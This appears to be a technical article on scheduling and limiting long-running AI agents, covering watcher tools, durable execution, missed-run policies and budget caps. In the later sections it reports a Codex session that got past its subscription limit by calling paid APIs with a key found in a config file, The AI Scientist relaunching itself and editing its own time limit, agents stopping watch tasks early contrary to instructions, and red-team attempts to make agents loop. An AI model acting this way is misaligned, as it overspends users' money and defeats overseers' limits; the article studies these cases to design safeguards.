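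One study compared an ordinary `sleep` tool with `wait_for`, a watcher that takes a condition in plain language and a time limit. Every second, `wait_for` takes a text snapshot of the page, picks out the parts that have changed, and asks the model only whether those changes meet the condition.

With GPT-5.4 and tasks of up to ten minutes, `wait_for` succeeded on 75% of tasks at a median cost of $0.23, while `sleep` succeeded on 68% at $1.17. Agents with `sleep` tended to sleep for only 5 to 10 seconds at a time, or not at all, so the conversation kept growing. On 40-minute tasks, success fell to 69% for `wait_for` and 56% for `sleep`, and costs rose to $0.48 and $4.65. `wait_for` was slower to react, at a median of 55 seconds after the event compared with 39 for `sleep`.

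Many of the failures with `sleep` came from stopping too soon. On the tasks where nothing ever happens, GPT-5.4 kept watching in 95% of cases with `wait_for` but in only 70% with `sleep`. In the logs, it ended the task by reporting that it had checked and found nothing, although the user had asked it to keep watching. An agent using `sleep` has to decide whether to continue far more often than one using `wait_for`, so it has more chances to decide wrongly.

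The advantage wasn't universal. On tasks where the agent had to act to find the information, such as by opening each conversation to look for an attachment, GPT-5.4 succeeded more often with `sleep` (60% against 50%). A tool that watches one page cannot detect what is behind a link. For the two weaker models in the study, GPT-4o and a small Qwen model, the success rate was almost the same with either tool, though `sleep` cost about twice as much.

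### Deciding without a language model

A few lines of code can check whether a test has failed, but deciding whether a user would welcome help at a given moment is harder, and many proactive assistants ask a language model to do it after every event. In *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a much smaller model to make this decision. It represents the user's recent activity as a graph linking events to the files, applications and web pages involved. After each event, it estimates the probability that the assistant should step in and ranks the items the assistant should look at. The language model runs only when that probability is at least 0.5.

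The researchers used recorded desktop activity to compare nine ways of making the decision. They scored each method by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that it ranks a random event that calls for help above a random one that doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5. The graph model scored 0.738, and the best language-model trigger scored 0.668. The graph model took 11 milliseconds per event on a server, compared with 40 and 79 for the two language models that gave a direct yes or no.

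That answers the title's question only for small language models. The researchers fine-tuned the ones in this comparison, which had at most 8 billion parameters, so the result doesn't show that a graph model judges timing better than a frontier model would. An AUC of 0.738 also means many mistakes.

The paper's main result, an average gain of 16.7 points of F1 across 14 language models, comes from the whole system. Running the language model at every event, with everything else unchanged, lowered the average by only 3.2 points. Replacing the ranked items with random ones lowered it by 8.6 points. On this benchmark, telling the agent what to look at mattered more than choosing when to wake it, although skipping events also saves model calls.

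A builder could use a small trained model as the condition in a watcher when no simple rule works. The model needs labelled examples of good and bad moments to interrupt, which a new product won't have.

### A project that took the clock away from its agents

Simulations leave out much of what goes wrong on a real machine. In *The AI Codebase Maturity Model*, Anderson (2026) describes using a group of coding agents to maintain an open-source dashboard for Kubernetes, which runs applications across many computers. At first the agents kept themselves running with their tools' scheduling features, including `/loop`, cron registration and scheduled wake-ups.

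These failed in several ways. A session would stop at a permission prompt with nobody there to answer. A long conversation would fill up and the agent would lose its instructions, or a rate limit would end the session and nothing would restart it. Some loops stopped firing. Anderson would wake to find every agent had been idle for hours, although there was still work to do.

He then built a system called Hive, which schedules agents from outside. Ordinary Linux tools keep the agent processes alive and control when each one works. Every five minutes a program counts the open issues and proposed changes, and adjusts how often each agent runs. The agent reads its instructions, does the work and returns to an idle prompt. Another program checks every 20 minutes that each agent has recently updated a file, and restarts any that hasn't. After repeated failures it stops trying and alerts a person.

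Anderson reports that this eliminated the silent stops. His is one maintainer's account of a system he built himself, after about a week in production, and he doesn't give failure counts from before and after. Hive also changed in several ways at once, so the account doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the external clock and how much from the health checks. It is still useful as a list of failures to look for, since simulated clocks can't reveal most of them.

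*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for a long-running agent loop. A separate scheduler checks how long ago the last session was active and restarts the loop if it has stalled.

An external clock can also fail silently. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of failures in one production system, describes a daily job that somebody had written, tested, registered and deployed, but that never ran because nobody had done the last step of adding a line to the cron table by hand. In another incident, an agent saved its notes in `HEARTBEAT.md`, a file that the software treated as heartbeat instructions. For the next 13 hours, the agent answered every user message with the heartbeat's "nothing to report" code. The software removed this code before delivery, so users received no replies.

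### An acceptance test

Before relying on a scheduling facility, a builder can run it against a fake version of the thing it will watch. For the programmer's request, that is a test service whose results follow a script. The script should include passing tests, failing tests, a queue that gets stuck overnight, a status request that times out, and tests that take three days. For each case, the builder writes down beforehand when the agent should run and how much delay is acceptable. The builder can then measure five things.

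| Measure | What counts | Case likely to expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed wakes | No run starts before the deadline for acting | The status request times out |
| Late wakes | A run starts, but after the acceptable delay | The tests fail just after a check |
| Needless wakes | A run starts when nothing calls for action | The queue sticks overnight |
| Early stopping | The agent ends its schedule while the tests are still unfinished | The tests take three days |
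| Spread | The gap between the best and worst of repeated runs | Every case, repeated |

The counts should come from the harness's log and the fake service's records, because an agent's own report can't show a missed run. The builder should also check what each run did, since an agent can wake on time and do nothing, or change code when it should only have reported a result.

Three successful runs are weak evidence that an agent wakes at the right time. If an agent fails independently in a fraction p of runs, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)^n. At the usual 95% level, three clean runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%. Twenty clean runs lower that limit to about 14%, and about 60 lower it to 5%. A simulated clock makes this many runs practical. The simulation should cover at least as much time as the longest job the facility will accept, because failures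 can appear late, as with the agent that worked for a week before it slept for three weeks.

After that, the facility needs to run for a few days in real time on the machine where it will be used, with its real permissions and rate limits. At some point the builder should kill the agent's session without warning and see how long it takes anyone to notice.

A plain cron job should also run the same cases, using the same prompt at a fixed interval. If the agent's timing saves few runs, or its worst result is much worse than cron's, the fixed schedule is the better choice, perhaps with permission for the agent to add checks.

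## Keeping a schedule alive through restarts and long waits

In Claude Code, the setup suggested for the programmer, a watcher with a one-off morning run as backup, could fail if her laptop restarted overnight. According to Anthropic, resuming a session does not restore background monitors or any one-off job whose scheduled time has passed. If the laptop restarts at midnight and she resumes the session at ten, after the morning run was due, she loses both the watcher and its backup.

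A scheduler on a server that stays up avoids that loss, but it still has to handle crashes mid-run and scheduled times that pass during an outage. The standard method is durable execution, in which the system records a program's progress so that it can resume the program after a crash or a long wait.

### Replaying a log of completed steps

Suppose the programmer's job is an ordinary program with five steps. It fetches the test status, prompts the model for the next action, emails a reviewer if the model's output calls for it, waits until nine the next morning, and checks the tests again. The developer wraps each step in a call to a durable-execution library, which writes the step's result, once it finishes, to a log that remains after the program stops.

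If the program crashes during the wait, the system restarts it from the first line. At each step the library looks for a saved result and, if it finds one, returns it instead of repeating the work, a process engineers call replay. The program passes through the first three steps in moments, without sending a second email, and reaches the wait with the same information as before.

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, uses replay in its Lambda durable functions. Lambda runs code on demand, and a call on the ordinary service can last at most 30 minutes. A durable execution can span many calls and last up to a year in total, according to AWS.

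Replay works only if the program takes the same path every time. A program that picks a random number between steps may branch differently during replay, and the saved results will no longer match the steps it runs. Anything that can vary has to happen inside a step, so that the log records its result and replay can reuse it.

A model can give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose it chose to email the reviewer, and the program crashed after sending the email. If replay called the model again, it might choose to wait, and the program would never reach the email step already in the log. The harness should therefore record each model response as a step, so that replay returns the original answer without paying for the tokens again.

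A crash during the model call itself is less serious, because nothing has acted on the lost answer. The system has no answer saved, so it calls the model again and may get a different one. Mistral, the French AI company, treats such a call as safe to repeat because the system still records only one completion.

The model call and the action it requests should be separate steps. In Temporal's durable-execution system, a step is called an activity. Temporal's *Activity Definition* explains that if one activity does three things and the third fails, Temporal repeats all three. An activity that called the model and sent an email could therefore send a second, differently worded email when retried. Smaller steps prevent this but make the log longer.

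### Timers as stored records

A restart sets an ordinary sleep command back to zero. A durable timer is a record of when to continue, so it survives. AWS's *Wait Operations* gives the calculation:

scheduled end = current time + wait duration

The library saves the end time, the program exits, and AWS starts it again at that time. If a ten-hour wait begins at 23:00, the saved end time is 09:00, and a crash at 03:00 doesn't change it. In an example from Restate, another durable-execution system, a service fails eight hours into a twelve-hour sleep and then sleeps only the remaining four hours.

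Long waits use almost no computing resources because no program has to stay in memory. AWS doesn't charge for the length of a wait, and according to Temporal's *Timers*, one worker process can support millions of timers.

In the AWS design, nobody can cancel a wait once it has started. If the programmer closes her pull request at midnight, the program will still wake at nine and must check whether any work remains. The execution also has a time limit that includes its waits. AWS's *Basic concepts* gives a default of 24 hours, so a three-day wait would fail unless the developer had raised the limit.

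### An email sent but not logged

Suppose the tests pass at 18:02 and the model outputs a request to email the reviewer. The library logs the model's response, records that the email step has started, and sends the message, which the email service accepts. The machine then loses power before the library can log the result.

After the restart, replay returns the saved test status and the saved model response. For the email step, the log has a start but no result. It would look the same if the power had failed just before the message left, so the library cannot determine whether the reviewer has the email. In the Temporal user forum thread *Does Temporal Cluster guarantee atomicity of function execution?*, a developer named andrey asked about nearly the same case, hoping the email would be sent exactly once. The reply confirmed that Temporal would run the step again.

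Running the step again is at-least-once execution, and here the reviewer gets two emails. At-most-once execution instead marks the step as interrupted and doesn't rerun it, so the reviewer gets one email or none. AWS's *Idempotency and retries* offers both, with at-least-once as the default. For at-most-once, the library waits for confirmation that the step's start has been logged before it does the work. The limit applies to each attempt, so the developer also has to turn off retries. A crash after the start is logged but before the email is sent would still leave the reviewer with no email, so AWS is too generous in describing this combination as running the step "exactly once".

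An idempotency key avoids the dilemma if the receiver supports it. The key is a label that the sender attaches to a request. The receiver stores the labels it has received and ignores any request that repeats one, so the sender can retry freely with the same key. This makes the request idempotent, meaning that sending it several times has the same effect as sending it once. Most payment services work this way.

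AWS advises generating the idempotency key inside a step, because a key generated outside one would change on replay. Temporal suggests building the key from the identifiers of the workflow run and the activity, which stay the same across retries.

A key based on the run is often too narrow for a scheduled agent. If the watcher and the morning run both find that the tests have passed, each uses its own key, and the reviewer gets two emails. A key built from the event, such as the pull request number, the commit and "tests passed", would prevent the second email. Cloudflare's *Durable execution with fibers* gives a similar example for incoming events, where the key comes from the event's own identifier, so a second delivery doesn't start a second job.

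The harness should also interpret the receiver's reply before the model sees it. A "duplicate request" error after a retry usually means the first attempt worked, and AWS advises treating it as success. A model that read the raw error might retry with a new key.

If the receiver doesn't support idempotency keys, the builder has to decide whether a repeated action or a missed one would do less harm. A second reminder is only a nuisance, so at-least-once execution is fine. AWS recommends at-most-once for card charges and one-off text messages. For the reviewer's email, the program could search the sent folder after a crash and send the message only if it isn't there.

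### Four schedulers compared

Temporal and AWS sell general systems for durable programs. Cloudflare's scheduler is part of its toolkit for building agents, and Hermes, from Nous Research, is a finished agent that people run on their own machines. The limits below come from each company's documentation.

| System | Longest wait | Guarantee | Missed times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Years, with no stated maximum | At least once for each step | Late timers fire when the service returns; recurring schedules catch up for a year by default |
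| AWS Lambda durable functions | One year | At least once by default; at most once per attempt as an option | A wait has a single end time, which is approximate |
| Cloudflare agent scheduler | No stated maximum | At least once, with up to six retries | Skips an interval run if the last one is still going; no stated rule for outages |
| Hermes | No stated maximum | No exactly-once guarantee; doesn't automatically repeat an interrupted run | Runs once late by default, or skips |

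Cloudflare and Hermes differ most in what happens after a crash. Cloudflare's *Schedule tasks* describes how each agent keeps a table of jobs in its own small database, and an alarm wakes the agent when a job is due. According to Cloudflare's *Alarms*, if an unexpected error ends the run, the alarm's code may start again from the beginning on another machine. That suits short code that is safe to repeat, but if the code starts a full agent run, the second attempt may repeat actions the first already took.

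For longer work, Cloudflare provides fibers, which are tasks that save snapshots of their progress. After a crash, the toolkit passes the last snapshot to a recovery function instead of replaying the program. The developer writes this function, which can resume the work, skip it or notify the user. If the developer has not written one, the toolkit logs a warning and deletes the record.

Hermes doesn't retry interrupted runs. According to Nous Research's *Scheduled Tasks (Cron)*, Hermes records each attempt before starting the model. If the process dies partway, Hermes marks the attempt "unknown" and leaves it for a person to review. The page is inconsistent about what happens next. According to one passage, the interrupted execution stays paused, but according to another, the job's next scheduled run can go ahead. Not retrying makes sense for an agent because its actions are harder to predict.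 A developer knows what a payment step does and can make it safe to repeat, but an agent run that died after 40 tool calls might have pushed code or posted comments.

Hermes does retry a job when the failed run can't have had any effect. If a recurring job fails on a network error before its first model call, Hermes tries again after 5, 15 and 30 minutes. It doesn't run a job when it can't write to its own records, for instance because the disk is full, since it might then run the job twice after recovery.

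A restart can also create duplicate schedules. In Cloudflare's toolkit, an agent's start-up code runs every time the agent wakes. If that code schedules a one-off delayed job, each wake adds another copy unless the developer turns on duplicate checking. Recurring jobs are checked by default, but the check only catches jobs whose schedule, function and stored data all match exactly, so a model that set up "check the tests" yesterday and "see whether the tests passed" today would create two jobs. Before creating a job, the agent should list the existing ones, and the harness could compare them by subject, such as the pull request number.

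### Deciding what to do about missed times

If a scheduler is down from six in the evening until eight the next morning, a job that runs every ten minutes misses 84 runs. Cadence, another workflow system, has settings for handling missed runs when someone resumes a paused schedule. It can skip them all (the default), run one, or run them all.

The programmer's check needs only one late run, since all 84 would read the same current test status. Skipping missed runs suits a message that is only useful at a particular time, such as a reminder that a meeting starts in ten minutes.

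Making up every missed run is right when each run covers its own period, like a daily summary of support messages. Temporal's *Schedule* attaches the originally scheduled time to each run it starts, and a harness should copy that time into the prompt to tell the agent which day to cover. Otherwise, seven late runs might each summarize today.

Many schedulers also have a catch-up window, which limits how late a run may start. Temporal's default is one year and its minimum is ten seconds. Mistral's *Workflow scheduling* also gives a default of 365 days. A year suits monthly invoices, because losing one is worse than sending it late. It is far too long for an agent that acts on its reading of the current situation, so the builder should set a shorter window for each job.

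Hermes sets its window to half the job's period, with a minimum of two minutes and a maximum of two hours. A ten-minute job gets five minutes, an hourly job gets 30, and a daily job gets two hours. Nous Research gives two conflicting descriptions of what the window does. According to one passage, Hermes makes up a missed run only within the window. According to a longer one, it runs the job once after an outage of any length, and the window applies only if the operator has turned catch-up off. An operator who cares about the difference can set the catch-up option for the individual job and test it.

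Hermes allows much less delay for one-off jobs. It drops a job that is more than 120 seconds late unless the user has turned on catch-up for it. Hermes would drop the programmer's nine o'clock backup run if the scheduler came back at 9:05. That is the wrong default for a backup, which is meant to run after something else has failed.

A run can also miss its time because the previous one is still going. Temporal's *Troubleshoot missed Schedule Actions* describes a job due every five minutes whose first run, at 09:00, takes 22 minutes. Under the default policy, Temporal skips the next four runs and starts the one due at 09:25. With a buffer of one, it keeps only the oldest waiting run, due at 09:05, and starts it at 09:22. If the agent's prompt includes the scheduled time, that time would already be 17 minutes old. Skipping is usually better for status checks.

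Whichever policy the builder picks, the user should be able to see which runs the scheduler skipped. Hermes adds a line such as "missed ×3" to the job's history, with the reason. Temporal counts runs skipped for lateness separately from runs skipped for overlap, and recommends an alert whenever a run falls outside the catch-up window.

### What changes during a long wait

A timer that fires correctly after three months may start a program whose surroundings have changed.

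The code may have changed by the time a waiting run wakes. AWS can pin an execution to the version of the code that started it, and its *Best practices for Lambda durable functions* warns developers against renaming steps while executions are in progress, because the system may then fail to match saved results to steps. Inngest's *Versioning* says that a waking run instead uses the current code and reuses saved results wherever the step names match. If a developer renames "send-email" to "notify-reviewer" during the wait, Inngest finds no result under the new name and sends the email again.

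Pinning is simpler for a wait of a few days. Over several months, pinned code can stop matching the services it calls, and it won't get security fixes. Long waits are easier to manage if the program finishes before the wait and leaves a trigger that starts a new execution with the current code.

The model may also be different, because Hermes chooses it when the job fires. It uses the job's own setting first, then a default for scheduled jobs, then the user's current chat model. A user who switches to a cheaper chat model may therefore unintentionally change the model for every job that has neither setting. Pinning a job to a model prevents this, but a pinned job never falls back to another provider, so it fails if the chosen one is unavailable. The agent cannot move a job to another model itself and can pin the current one only when the user asks.

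Pinning a job to a model fixes only the model's name. If the provider later points that name at a newer version, the job will run on that version, so pinning a dated version is safer where one exists. In a durable program, replay can give a new model a history of decisions that an older model made. The new model might not have made the same decisions, and the harness should include the time of each one in the history.

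A stored prompt's wording stays the same, but the things it refers to can change. Hermes loads a job's skills and the project's instruction files when the job runs, so editing either can change what an old prompt does, which is often what the user wants. For a prompt like "continue with the next step", Cloudflare's *Long-running agents* suggests saving a short note before the wait that states what the agent is waiting for and what to do if that succeeds or fails. For longer work, a written plan with the current step marked serves the same purpose.

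During a long wait, the agent's surroundings change the most. Someone may have closed the pull request or fixed the tests, and the access token may have expired. Cloudflare recommends checking how old an interrupted chat reply is. If it is more than a few minutes old, the agent can save the partial answer without continuing it, since an old reply that suddenly resumes would surprise the user.

| What can change | Pin when scheduling | Recheck on waking |
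|---|---|---|
| Code | The version, for waits of days; the step names | Whether the current code can read the old log |
| Model | A dated version, if the provider has one | Whether that version is still available |
| Prompt | The full instruction, the user's restrictions and the date of writing | Later messages from the user and current project instructions |
| The world | The identity of the thing to act on, such as a commit | Whether it still exists, whether it has changed and how late the run is |

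The commit is the most useful thing to pin for the programmer's morning run, because if a colleague adds a change overnight, the tests may pass on code she has never seen. Her stored prompt should include the commit and the scheduled time, with an instruction to compare them with the current commit and time before doing anything else. If the commit has changed, the agent should report that and stop. If the run is only late, the agent can still report the test result, because reading the status at eleven instead of nine does no extra harm.

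## Limiting how many runs an agent can start and what they cost

A scheduler that keeps jobs across restarts also keeps the ones created by mistake. For example, the programmer's agent might add a new check that runs every ten minutes each time an existing check finds the tests unfinished. If the jobs existed only in her session, closing it would clear them, but a durable scheduler restores them all. The builder therefore has to limit how many runs an agent can start and how much they can spend, and the limits have to work overnight, when nobody is watching.

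### When runs start more runs

Say that each run starts m further runs on average. One start leads to m runs in the next round, m² in the round after that, and so on. When m is below 1, the total, including the first run, is

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m)

If each run schedules an average of 0.5 follow-ups (m = 0.5), one start leads to an average of two runs in total. At m = 0.9 it leads to ten, and at 0.95 to twenty. A prompt change or a new model that raises m only slightly can therefore double the cost.

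If every run schedules exactly one successor (m = 1), the chain never ends. Its total cost rises at a steady rate, so a user may take weeks to notice it. If runs schedule more than one successor on average (m > 1), the number of runs grows exponentially.

The total number of runs from one start varies widely around its average. If the number of follow-ups each run schedules has a Poisson distribution with mean m, the standard deviation of the total is the square root of m/(1 − m)³. At m = 0.9, the average total is ten runs and the standard deviation is 30. About 41% of starts lead to no follow-ups and about 2% lead to more than a hundred runs, so a builder could easily try the facility ten times and see nothing wrong.

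Suppose an hourly job adds another hourly job each time it fires, so that each run leads to two runs an hour later. An ordinary prompt such as "Make sure an hourly check exists" would cause this if the agent never lists the jobs it already has. There are two jobs after the first hour, four after the second and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 after ten hours. The problem would be easy to miss at first because the first five hours produce only 31 runs, while the next five produce 992.

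Costs can also climb when an agent runs at a constant rate. A heartbeat every half hour runs 48 times a day. If each run sends 50,000 tokens of context, the runs use 72 million input tokens in 30 days, whether or not there was anything to do. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, reported on an OpenClaw user whose heartbeat sent 120,000 tokens each time, at about $0.75 a check, so around 25 checks overnight cost almost $19. At the same price per token, the 72 million tokens would cost $450. *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson*, an OpenClaw user's account on Hugging Face, mentions people who lost $20 in a night to a misconfigured heartbeat.

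### How AWS Lambda counts a chain

Runaway loops were a problem for programmers before language models could schedule anything. In serverless computing, a developer uploads a function and the cloud provider runs it whenever a chosen event occurs. On AWS Lambda, for example, a message arriving in one queue can start a function that processes it and puts the result in a second queue. AWS describes a misconfigured function that writes its result back to the first queue. Each result then starts the function again, and the loop can use up all the computing capacity the account is allowed.

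Lambda catches such loops by attaching a count to each event. AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops* explains that the count travels in a tracing header, a line of metadata that AWS services pass along with the event. *Detect recursive loop and stop run-away AWS Lambda function* shows that the header contains a short code for the function, followed by a counter that starts at zero and goes up by one with each invocation. After about 16 invocations in the same chain, Lambda blocks the next one and notifies the account owner. The feature is on by default, and AWS (2026) extended it to all its commercial regions on 31 August.

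The count works only if every service in the loop passes it on. Lambda can follow a chain through its own functions and four other AWS services, including the queue service, but it cannot detect a loop that passes through any other service, such as the DynamoDB database. The function also has to use a recent enough version of AWS's programming library.

This kind of count fails even more easily with an agent. When a model reads a message and then creates a cron job, nothing links the two unless the harness records the link.

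Counting the invocations in a chain limits only the chain's length. If each invocation sent two messages and every branch kept its own count, a limit of 16 would still allow 65,535 invocations. A faulty function can reach that limit in seconds, but an agent that schedules itself once a week would take almost four months.

### Four attempts to make agents loop

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-week test in February 2026 in which twenty invited AI researchers tried to break six OpenClaw agents. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine that ran around the clock, with email, the chat service Discord, unrestricted use of the command line, and permission to rewrite its own instructions. Heartbeats and cron jobs let the agents act between messages.

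Someone who did not own the agents tried four times to get them into an endless loop.

1. The tester asked an agent named Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash found one recent change, waited about three minutes with growing intervals, and stopped.
2. Ash then had to write the time of each check into its `HEARTBEAT.md` file and watch that same file, so that every check would cause a change. Ash handed the job to two background scripts with no stopping condition and announced that the setup was complete. When the tester asked about doing this for ten files, Ash listed the problems, including wasted resources, but left the scripts running and offered to build a larger version.
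3. Ash contacted another agent, Flux, to compare notes. Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code for comparison. It sorted out the confusion after about six minutes and ended the conversation.
4. The tester told both agents to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a further question. They kept this up for at least nine days and designed a protocol for coordinating agents along the way. Flux also created a cron job to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely.

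The relay used only about 60,000 tokens, half of what the OpenClaw user's heartbeat sent in a single check. The cost was trivial, but nothing in the relay's setup would have stopped it, and the person who started it was not paying for it.

The agents almost never scheduled work for themselves unless someone explicitly told them to. An agent setting up an email account, for instance, could have put the remaining steps into its heartbeat file and worked through them overnight. Instead, agents went back to people for directions, even when told to act autonomously. In the formula, m was close to zero when nobody asked for a schedule.

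That finding is weaker than it sounds, because OpenClaw's heartbeats and cron jobs were faulty during the study and often failed to fire. The researchers upgraded the software on 10 February and still did not see agents scheduling their own work, but they had only the rest of the two-week study to observe this. They were also looking for individual examples of failure, so they did not measure how often failures occurred. The processes with no set end came from ordinary requests to monitor a file or answer a message, so an agent that never schedules anything on its own initiative can still leave many processes running after a request.

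### A session that continued past its limit

In July 2026 a developer split a large image and video analysis job among ten Codex sessions on a ChatGPT subscription and told each to keep working until its batch was complete. According to the developer's post on OpenAI's forum, *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, one session reached the subscription's usage limit and kept working by writing programs that called OpenAI's paid API, using a key from a configuration file in its working folder. The developer had forbidden it to use the ChatGPT website but had not mentioned paid APIs.

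On 19 July those programs made 1,917 requests and used 62.2 million tokens, costing about $453. The account had a $600 spending limit, with alerts at 80% and 100%, but the July bill came to $812.47. The developer doesn't allege a malfunction and advises treating such limits as "alarms rather than brakes".

This is one developer's account, though it quotes logs and billing records in detail. The order of events is uncertain, because the developer says the session wrote the programs after it hit the limit, but the line numbers in the post put the first program at the start of the transcript and the limit notice at the end. Either way, the plan's limit applied to one way of calling the model but not to another.

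Codex's request log contained none of the paid calls because separate Python processes made them, so a quota on Codex's calls would not have counted them. The programs could also use Google's Gemini, and that account was billed too.

The limit notice gave the date the plan would be available again, six days later. An agent with a scheduling tool could have saved its progress, scheduled one run for that date and stopped.

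An older case shows a similar weakness. *The AI Scientist* (2024) describes a system that ran machine-learning experiments on its own. In one run, it added a command that made its experiment code relaunch itself, and the processes multiplied until people stepped in. In other runs, it exceeded its time limit, which was a number in a file it could edit, and tried to extend the limit by editing the code. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reproduces both changes.

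### Quotas in use

Existing schedulers limit agents in different ways. Nous Research removes the scheduling tool from Hermes runs that the scheduler started. Anthropic allows up to 50 scheduled tasks at once in a Claude Code session. Docker rejects recurring schedules with intervals under a minute. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a system for long-lived agents that allows 20 autonomous runs and 500,000 tokens an hour by default.

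Another option is to limit the generation number, which is the number of scheduling decisions agents have made between the last human instruction and a given run. The table shows how each limit, used alone, affects the hourly job that adds another hourly job and a one-off run that always schedules its successor. In both cases, a person asked for the original job in a chat.

| Limit | Hourly jobs after ten hours | One-off run that schedules the next |
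|---|---|---|
| None | 1,024 | Never ends |
| No scheduling from scheduled runs (Hermes) | 1 | Ends after one run |
| 50 tasks at once (Claude Code) | 50 | Never ends |
| One-minute minimum interval (Docker) | 1,024 | Never ends, with no minimum delay |
| 20 runs an hour (Springdrift) | 132 | Never ends, at up to 20 runs an hour |
| Generation number of at most 3 | 56 | Ends after three runs |

Hermes has the strictest rule. It would have blocked the programmer's morning run, because the agent scheduled that run during a check that a trigger started. An operator can lift the ban with the setting `allow_agent_scheduling: true`, which lets a scheduled agent create, change and remove jobs like any chat session. Its jobs go into the same list as the user's own, where the user can delete them. Nous Research recommends prompts that update existing jobs rather than create new ones.

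Hermes bans scheduled runs from using the agent's scheduling tool, but it also has a terminal command that creates jobs. An operator should test whether a scheduled run can use that command. The ban also doesn't stop a chat session from creating 40 jobs at once.

Claude Code's limit of 50 tasks applies to each session separately and counts only tasks that exist at the same time. A chain of one-off runs, each scheduling the next, takes up one place at a time and never reaches the limit. A cap on the total number of runs would limit such a chain. Claude Code has a cap of this kind for workflows, which are scripts that start many agents. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) gives the workflow limits as 16 agents at once by default and 1,000 in total per run, and describes the size guideline a user can set as only advice to the model.

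Docker's minimum interval is meant to catch typing errors such as `every:1s` in place of `every:1h`, which would start a run every second. One-off schedules are exempt because they fire only once, but an agent could still run repeatedly with almost no gap by setting a new one-second timer at the end of every run.

Springdrift's hourly limits contain rapid growth, whatever its cause. When either limit is reached, the scheduler skips jobs until the next window. But a faulty job can stay just under the limit of 500,000 tokens an hour indefinitely, using almost 12 million tokens a day, or about $75 at the price the OpenClaw user paid. It can also use up the hour's allowance before an important job comes due. A daily limit would help with the cost, and reserving part of the allowance for important jobs would protect ones like the programmer's morning run.

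Nearly every agent framework also caps the number of model calls in one run, but Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Agents Do Not Stop* why this is not enough. They wrote a program to find loops in source code that can keep calling a model with no effective limit, and ran it on 6,549 agent projects. It flagged 74 loops, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. Sometimes a limit existed but did not cover the loop. For example, a cap on one agent's turns does not limit an outer loop that keeps starting that agent, and a schedule is such a loop. Because the program looks for flaws visible in the code, it would not find an agent that keeps choosing to schedule another run.

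### Limiting the generation number

The programmer's ten-minute checks are generation 1, because the agent made one scheduling decision after her request. The morning run, which the agent scheduled during one of those checks, is generation 2. The harness can work this out whenever an agent creates a trigger:

generation of the new trigger's runs = generation of the current run + 1

A run that a person starts counts as 0. If the result is above the limit, the harness refuses to create the trigger.

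A generation limit keeps the number of jobs from growing exponentially. Suppose each hourly job adds another hourly job every time it runs. With a limit of 3, the original job is generation 1, the jobs it adds are generation 2, and the jobs those add are generation 3, which can't add any. After ten hours there are 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 jobs, compared with 1,024 without a limit. The number still grows because a recurring job keeps the same generation number each time it runs, so jobs in generations 1 and 2 can go on adding more. The system therefore also needs a cap on the number of live jobs.

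The closest published parallels are limits on agents that start other agents immediately. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) lets helpers start their own helpers, to a default depth of 3, and Springdrift has the same default for delegation. Lambda's limit of 16 suits ordinary functions, which may have good reason to pass a message through many steps. A smaller limit seems right for scheduled agents, because each generation adds a decision the user has not seen. A limit of two is enough to let a follow-up schedule one more follow-up.

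*LCM* (2026) replaces the depth limit with a rule that an agent may delegate only a task strictly smaller than its own, so the chain must eventually reach an agent that does the work itself. No runaway delegation occurred in its evaluation. The rule could suit an agent that works through a long plan over several days, but it doesn't fit monitoring, where every check repeats the same task.

The harness must count an agent's runs itself, since the agent could report the number wrongly or leave it out. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) describes a harness that gives each new worker a task identifier from a limited pool, rather than relying on the agent to report which task it is running. Once the pool is empty, any extra workers the agent starts get no task. A scheduler could limit triggers the same way, by requiring a permit from a limited pool to create each one.

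Some scheduling decisions create no trigger. An OpenClaw agent can rewrite the checklist for its later heartbeats, which gives them new work without adding a job. If the harness doesn't count that edit as a scheduling decision, the agent can use heartbeats to get around the limit.

### Dividing one budget among later runs

Limiting the number of runs does little to control cost, because one run may use a thousand tokens and another a million. A budget limits cost directly, but only if later runs share it. If each run instead gets its own one-dollar budget, a thousand runs may cost a thousand dollars.

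The remedy is to take each later run's allowance out of the budget of the run that schedules it. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) states the rule for agents that start other agents:

own spending + sum of the children's budgets ≤ own budget

If the rule holds at every step, the whole tree stays within the first budget, which is the amount the person allowed. An agent with no children spends at most its own budget. If all of an agent's children stay within their budgets, the agent and its descendants together stay within the agent's budget, and the same reasoning applies at each level up to the first agent. The limit holds for any number of runs, even when m is above 1.

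If the only rule is that each child's budget must be smaller than its parent's, ten children could together spend almost ten times the parent's budget. To prevent this, the agent programming library described in *Concordat* (2026) subtracts each child's allowance from its parent's budget. An early version accepted negative allowances, so an agent could give a child minus 50 tokens and gain 50 itself. The next version fixed this.

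*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) treats a budget as a list of separate amounts, such as cents and numbers of actions, that can't be exchanged for one another. An agent that saves tokens therefore can't use them to send more emails.

For a recurring job, the harness would store the allowance with the trigger and subtract the cost of each run. The job would stop when the allowance ran out, or earlier if something else ended it, such as the job's expiry date in Claude Code.

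A hard budget can also cut off useful work. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gave agents 5 million tokens to build efficient ways of processing large amounts of data, and the harness stopped many of them when they ran out. Without the cutoff, some improved substantially, but most still did worse than the underlying model answering directly. Another agent stopped by itself with almost 4.95 million tokens left, after delivering 49 answers when there were millions to find. Raising the budget therefore doesn't reliably fix poor work. The harness should still show the agent how many tokens remain and reserve enough for a final report.

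### Why a limit has to stop the next run

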